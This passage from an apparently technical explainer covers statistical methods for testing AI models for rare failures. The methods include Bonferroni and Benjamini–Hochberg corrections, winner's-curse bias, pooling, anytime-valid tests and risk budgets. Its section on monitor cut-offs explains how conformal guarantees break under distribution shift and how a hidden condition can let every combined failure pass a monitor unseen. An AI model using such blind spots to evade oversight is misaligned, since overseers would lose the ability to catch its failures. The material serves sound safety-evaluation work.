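| Bonferroni, 5% | 9 | 7 | 0.01 |

The first row has fewer than 500 false flags because failures come in whole numbers. Three failures are too few for a flag at the 5% level, and a sound variant has four or more only 1.9% of the time.

Bonferroni misses 93 of the 100 faulty combinations, a serious drawback when a second test could identify the false alarms. A company worried about safety could use the first rule and then draw 5,000 new outputs for each of the roughly 260 flagged combinations. In that test, sound combinations would average five failures and faulty ones 25, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

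Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, they showed that the false discovery rate is at most q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is about 9.8q for 10,000 tests. A developer who can't rule out other kinds of dependence can divide q by 9.8, but will miss more faults. The rate is also an average over repeated rounds of testing. If false alarms cluster, a 5% false discovery rate can mean no false flags in most rounds and a great many in a few.

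Another option is to use a correction that accounts for the correlations between tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several corrections that resample the data, such as the Westfall–Young method. These methods shuffle or redraw whole test items, which preserves the correlations between models. They then measure how extreme the most extreme result tends to be by chance. When tests are strongly correlated, the resulting threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's.

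Corrections can change the conclusions of ordinary model comparisons too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.11. Among the ten pairs whose scores differed by 2 to 5 percentage points, the test could not separate four before correction and six after correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure overturned no findings for pairs that differed by more than about five points.

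### Clearing every variant at once

None of these corrections limits the chance of clearing a faulty variant. As the rule of three implies, 2,995 clean outputs are enough to show with 95% confidence that one variant fails less than 0.1% of the time. But if all 500 variants failed at exactly that rate, about 25 would pass such a test. To keep the chance of clearing any faulty variant below 5%, each one needs a test that a faulty variant passes with probability at most 0.05/500 = 0.0001:

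0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.0001, so n = 9,206.

Covering all the variants takes 9,206 outputs per variant, only about three times as many as testing a single variant, because the number required per variant grows with the logarithm of the number of variants. Covering all 20 faults as well takes 12,200 outputs per variant, if the company checks every output for every fault. Assuming that the variants' tests are independent would reduce the 9,206 outputs by only 25, so there is little reason to assume it.

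The harder requirement is that all the outputs be clean, because the 500 tests together use 4.6 million of them. Even if every variant failed only once in a million outputs, 1,000 times less often than the company allows, the chance that all 500 would pass would be about 1%. A company should therefore either expect to clear most, but not all, of its variants in the first round or use longer tests that allow a few failures.

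A claim about the average requires far fewer outputs. Six clean outputs from each of the 500 variants, 3,000 in all, show with 95% confidence that their average failure rate is below 0.1%. But the average would also be 0.1% if one variant failed in half its outputs and the other 499 never failed.

When a joint event consists of successive steps, the limit that a clean record puts on its probability also depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that must complete four steps to finish a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. Under the paper's assumptions, this shows with 97.5% confidence that the product of the four success probabilities is at most about 60 in a million. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its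 chance of finishing the task is therefore at most 1% over 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts.

The main assumption is that no step becomes more likely to succeed than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. A common cause, such as a hidden condition that makes every step succeed, would violate this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also require testers to set the number of trials and the rule for passing before they see any results.

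### Choosing a variant because it passed

Suppose all 500 variants fail in 0.3% of outputs, three times the acceptable rate. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 5% chance of finding no failures in any given variant (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0496), so about 25 variants will show none. A developer who releases one of those 25 gets one that is no better than the other 475. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate of each of the 25 is 0.299%, just below the true rate. The method allows these limits to be too low for about 5% of variants, and the developer has chosen from that 5%.

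The same thing happens when people pick the model with the highest score, and statisticians call it the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the test questions, ranked the models again, and calculated how much the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than this correction.

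AI systems that improve themselves can repeat this selection many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite if it scored higher on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

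A fresh test also works for rare failures. If the developer picks one clean variant and tests it again, 2,995 new clean outputs give a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. This limit needs no correction for the other 499 variants, because the new outputs were not used to choose the variant. A variant with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass this second test about once in 8,000 tries.

The developer needs the correction again if it retests several variants and releases whichever passes. If all 25 get another 1,000 outputs, there is a 72% chance that at least one is clean again. Correcting for 25 candidates requires 6,212 new outputs from each. The two rounds together use about 655,000 outputs, a seventh of the 4.6 million needed to test all 500 variants at the stricter level from the start.

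*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that adds randomness to the choice of winner and then corrects the estimate for how the choice was made. This could help when fresh data are hard to get, but it is usually easy to generate enough new outputs from a language model for a separate test.

### Pooling results across variants

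A hierarchical model treats the variants' failure rates as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and combines it with each variant's own results. When every variant fails 0.3% of the time, the number of failures in 1,000 outputs averages 3 with a variance of about 3, as expected from sampling noise alone. The results then give no evidence that the variants differ, so the model estimates a rate of about 0.3% for all of them, including the 25 clean ones. Pooling the results this way corrects the selection error without another test.

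If the variance were 12 instead, the variants would really differ. A beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 332 matches that average and variance. After x failures in n outputs, the estimate for a variant is

(a + x) / (a + b + n),

which is 0.075% for a clean variant and 0.83% for one with ten failures. Both are closer to the average than the variant's own results, which are 0% and 1%.

Hu and Tang tested a similar correction on their rewritten instructions. With 16 test questions, the best rewrite's apparent advantage over the others in its round was 5.0 points too high on average, and pooling reduced this error to 0.6 points. But a version that assumed a normal distribution gave the test scores too much weight when a few rewrites performed catastrophically.

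Such outliers are the main danger of pooling. Suppose 495 variants fail 0.1% of the time, the other five fail 5% of the time, and the company draws 100 outputs from each. If a bad variant fails five times, a beta distribution matching the average and variance of all 500 failure rates gives an estimate of about 3% for it. The hundreds of good variants pull the estimate below its true 5%, although they have nothing to do with why this one is bad.

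Pooling can make a variant with little data of its own look better than it should. If 499 variants have each produced 10,000 clean outputs and a new one has produced 100, pooling will give the new variant a tiny estimated failure rate based almost entirely on the others. Its own results are consistent with a rate of up to 3%. If the company fine-tuned the new variant on different data, the 3% limit is safer to use.

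Rare failures can also make these hierarchical models hard to fit. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, an AI model's runs were either all correct or all wrong in 81.9% of task-method combinations, and the usual hierarchical model for yes-or-no results had no finite best fit. In a test for rare failures, most variants would have no failures, so the result would depend heavily on the assumed distribution.

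### Looking at the results before the test ends

Developers often watch results as they arrive, which gives them another chance to select a lucky one. Suppose a variant fails in 0.1% of outputs, and a developer restarts the count after every failure until 2,995 outputs in a row are clean. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the variant will eventually pass, after about 19,000 outputs on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary p-value checked continuously is similarly certain to become significant eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true.

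Anytime-valid tests allow a developer to check the results after every output and stop at any point. The developer keeps a running score that works like a gambler's wealth. To show that a variant fails less than 0.1% of the time, the developer starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on a lower failure rate, such as 0.01%. Each result multiplies the wealth by the result's probability at the lower rate divided by its probability at the 0.1% limit. A clean output multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.

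If the variant's true rate is 0.1% or higher, the bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The developer can therefore clear the variant with 95% confidence as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Without failures, this takes 3,327 outputs, 11% more than the fixed test. A failure adds about 2,560 outputs, whereas in the fixed test the developer would have to start again with a new design. To clear 500 variants jointly, the developer needs each variant's wealth to reach 10,000.

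The scores are also known as e-values, and the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value no matter how they depend on one another, according to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026). A developer could therefore bet against the claim that a variant has none of the 20 faults, with one bet per fault, and average the 20 scores. But if only one fault is present and the other scores fall to nearly zero, that fault's score has to reach 400, the same threshold that Bonferroni would set, before the average reaches 20.

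Zhou and colleagues used this approach to search for weak spots, with the tester choosing each new case after seeing the earlier results. They tested a system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall and ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. They looked for any group that made up at least 5% of inputs and had accuracy below 83%. An automatic tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer cases than fixed sampling plans. In their simulations, a tester who knew where the problem was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases.

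Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, systems with a real weak spot often passed when the tester used a poor strategy. A search of this size is also far too small to reliably find a combined failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. An anytime-valid test does not correct for selection either. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the tester picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the same questions in later rounds.

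### Setting a monitor's cut-off

A company may instead accept that a model sometimes fails and control how many failures get past a monitor. Conformal risk control does this with a set of n labelled outputs, known as the calibration set. Suppose the monitor gives every output a suspicion score and blocks those above a cut-off. The loss is 1 if an output contains a combined failure and the monitor lets it through, and 0 otherwise. The company chooses the highest cut-off for which

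(n / (n + 1)) × (average loss in the calibration set) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The chance that the next output is a missed failure is then at most α. For α = 0.1%, this requires at least 999 labelled outputs, a third as many as a 95% confidence limit requires. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so the cut-off from its actual set may miss failures in more than 0.1% of outputs. For α of one in a million, the company would need 999,999 labelled outputs even if none contained a missed failure.

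The guarantee has two main assumptions. The first is that lowering the cut-off never increases the loss. This is true here, but it may not be if the loss is the share of passed outputs that are harmful, for example. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix that replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which is safe but can block many more outputs. The second assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration outputs and the next output were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails when users change what they ask or the company changes the model.

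In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested a related method, which aims for 90% confidence, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. When Kotte used the method to set a cut-off on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. An anytime-valid monitor that kept receiving correct labels certified none of the 16.

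Ordinary accuracy figures can understate the harm done by a change of data. In Li's network-traffic experiment, classifiers gave sets of labels meant to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets never contained the correct label, even for a classifier whose single best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed that something was wrong.

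Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only the average over all inputs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for every kind of input are generally impossible with finite data. The hidden condition in the coding-agent example occurs in one task in 10,000, so a monitor could miss every combined failure in those tasks and still meet a 0.1% target overall.

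Strict error targets can also make a model useless by forcing it to withhold too many answers. Kotte calculates that if a model is wrong on a fraction μ of inputs, it must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers to keep the error rate among the rest at α. With 24% errors and a 10% target, it must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even with a perfect measure of which ones are wrong.

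### Dividing an allowed failure rate

A risk budget sets a total failure rate and divides it among properties. If the shares are α₁, …, αₖ, the union bound gives

P(at least one failure) ≤ α₁ + … + αₖ,

however the failures are related. A total of 0.1% divided equally among 20 faults allows each a rate of 0.005%. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk over time, divides the allowed probability by both the number of components and the number of future steps. With three components, 100 steps and a total of 1%, each component gets about 0.003% per step. The paper calls an equal split simple but conservative, and suggests uneven shares when better information is available.

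Cost is one reason for an uneven split. The number of clean outputs needed to verify a share αₖ is proportional to 1/αₖ, so the cheapest split makes each share proportional to the square root of the cost per test output. If one fault costs 100 times as much per output to check as another, its share should be ten times as large. For a total of 0.1%, this split costs 40% less than an equal one.

A company doesn't need a separate share for every dangerous combination. If every such combination includes a wrong deletion, the limit on wrong deletions covers them all. This limit may be much stricter than necessary when most wrong deletions are harmless by themselves.

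*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an error budget among three models. The first model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to the next. Only one model's answer to each question is accepted, so the models' rates of accepted errors, measured over all questions, add up exactly to the total rate. If a model answers ten of 100 questions and gets two wrong, it adds two percentage points to the total, although its own error rate is 20%. The researchers used separate data to set the cut-offs, choose among the candidate budgets and check the result, which avoids the selection problem. On three benchmarks, their system's rate of accepted errors was 1.33 to 2.00 percentage points lower than that of a system with only an overall limit. The error budget was 45%, though, so the experiment shows little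 about controlling rare failures.

The allowed chance of error has to be divided among the faults, as well as the failure rate. To show that each of 20 faults has a rate below 0.005%, with 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once, the company needs about 120,000 clean outputs for each fault. If it can check every output for all 20 faults, it should instead count outputs with any fault, because 2,995 clean outputs are then enough to show with 95% confidence that the total rate is below 0.1%. Dividing the failure rate among faults is most useful when the tests have to be separate, for example because different companies supply the parts of a system.

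On the two-step network-traffic system, Li found that counting failures of the whole system directly gave a limit 13.7% lower than adding up the limits for the two steps. But with too few labelled cases, the direct limit was higher than the sum. When Li kept the separate limits and used joint data only to estimate how often both steps failed together, the improvement averaged 0.6%.
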